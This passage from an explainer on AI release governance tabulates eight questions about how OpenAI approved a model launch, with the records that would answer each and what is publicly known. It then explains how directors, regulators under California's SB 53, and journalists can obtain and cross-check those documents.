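| 1. What exactly did the company approve? | The approval, with the model version, users and abilities it covers | Selected organisations first, then paying customers; the riskiest cyber abilities only for a small group |
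| 2. Who approved it, and when? | A signed and dated record of the decision | No name |
| 3. Which rules applied? | The safety policy in force that day, with any written interpretation | The April 2025 framework, parts of which OpenAI was rewriting |
| 4. What did the advisers recommend? | The SAG's recommendation and the minutes of its meeting | Neither September post mentions the group |
| 5. What did the tests show? | The Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, with a list of unfinished tests | Many results; one round of testing was unfinished when OpenAI called the safeguards sufficient |
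| 6. Did anyone object? | A record of dissent, and the SB 53 complaints shared with directors | Nothing |
| 7. Who checked from outside? | The assessor's contract and report, with its refused requests and redactions | The four embedded agreements came more than ten weeks later |
| 8. What would make the company withdraw the model? | Written conditions, and the name of the person who can order it | The board can reverse a release, but the framework does not specify which of OpenAI's two boards |

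A director should be able to get all of these documents, and should ask for them before the release and check their dates. If the approval is older than the Safeguards Report, whoever signed it decided before seeing the case for safety. A launch announcement older than both is also a warning sign.

A regulator can ask for the same papers, but may need a subpoena or a specific legal power to get them. In California, it could start with the summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 requires, then ask whether the company relied on the same evidence when it approved the model. It should also ask the assessor, separately from the company, which requests the company refused.

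A journalist will usually get only the published documents, and can compare them with earlier versions to see whether a rule changed shortly before the release. To find out what the documents leave out, the journalist can ask narrow questions, which are harder to evade than a general one about safety. A spokesperson who won't discuss the SAG's advice may still say whether the chief executive received it in writing before approving the model.
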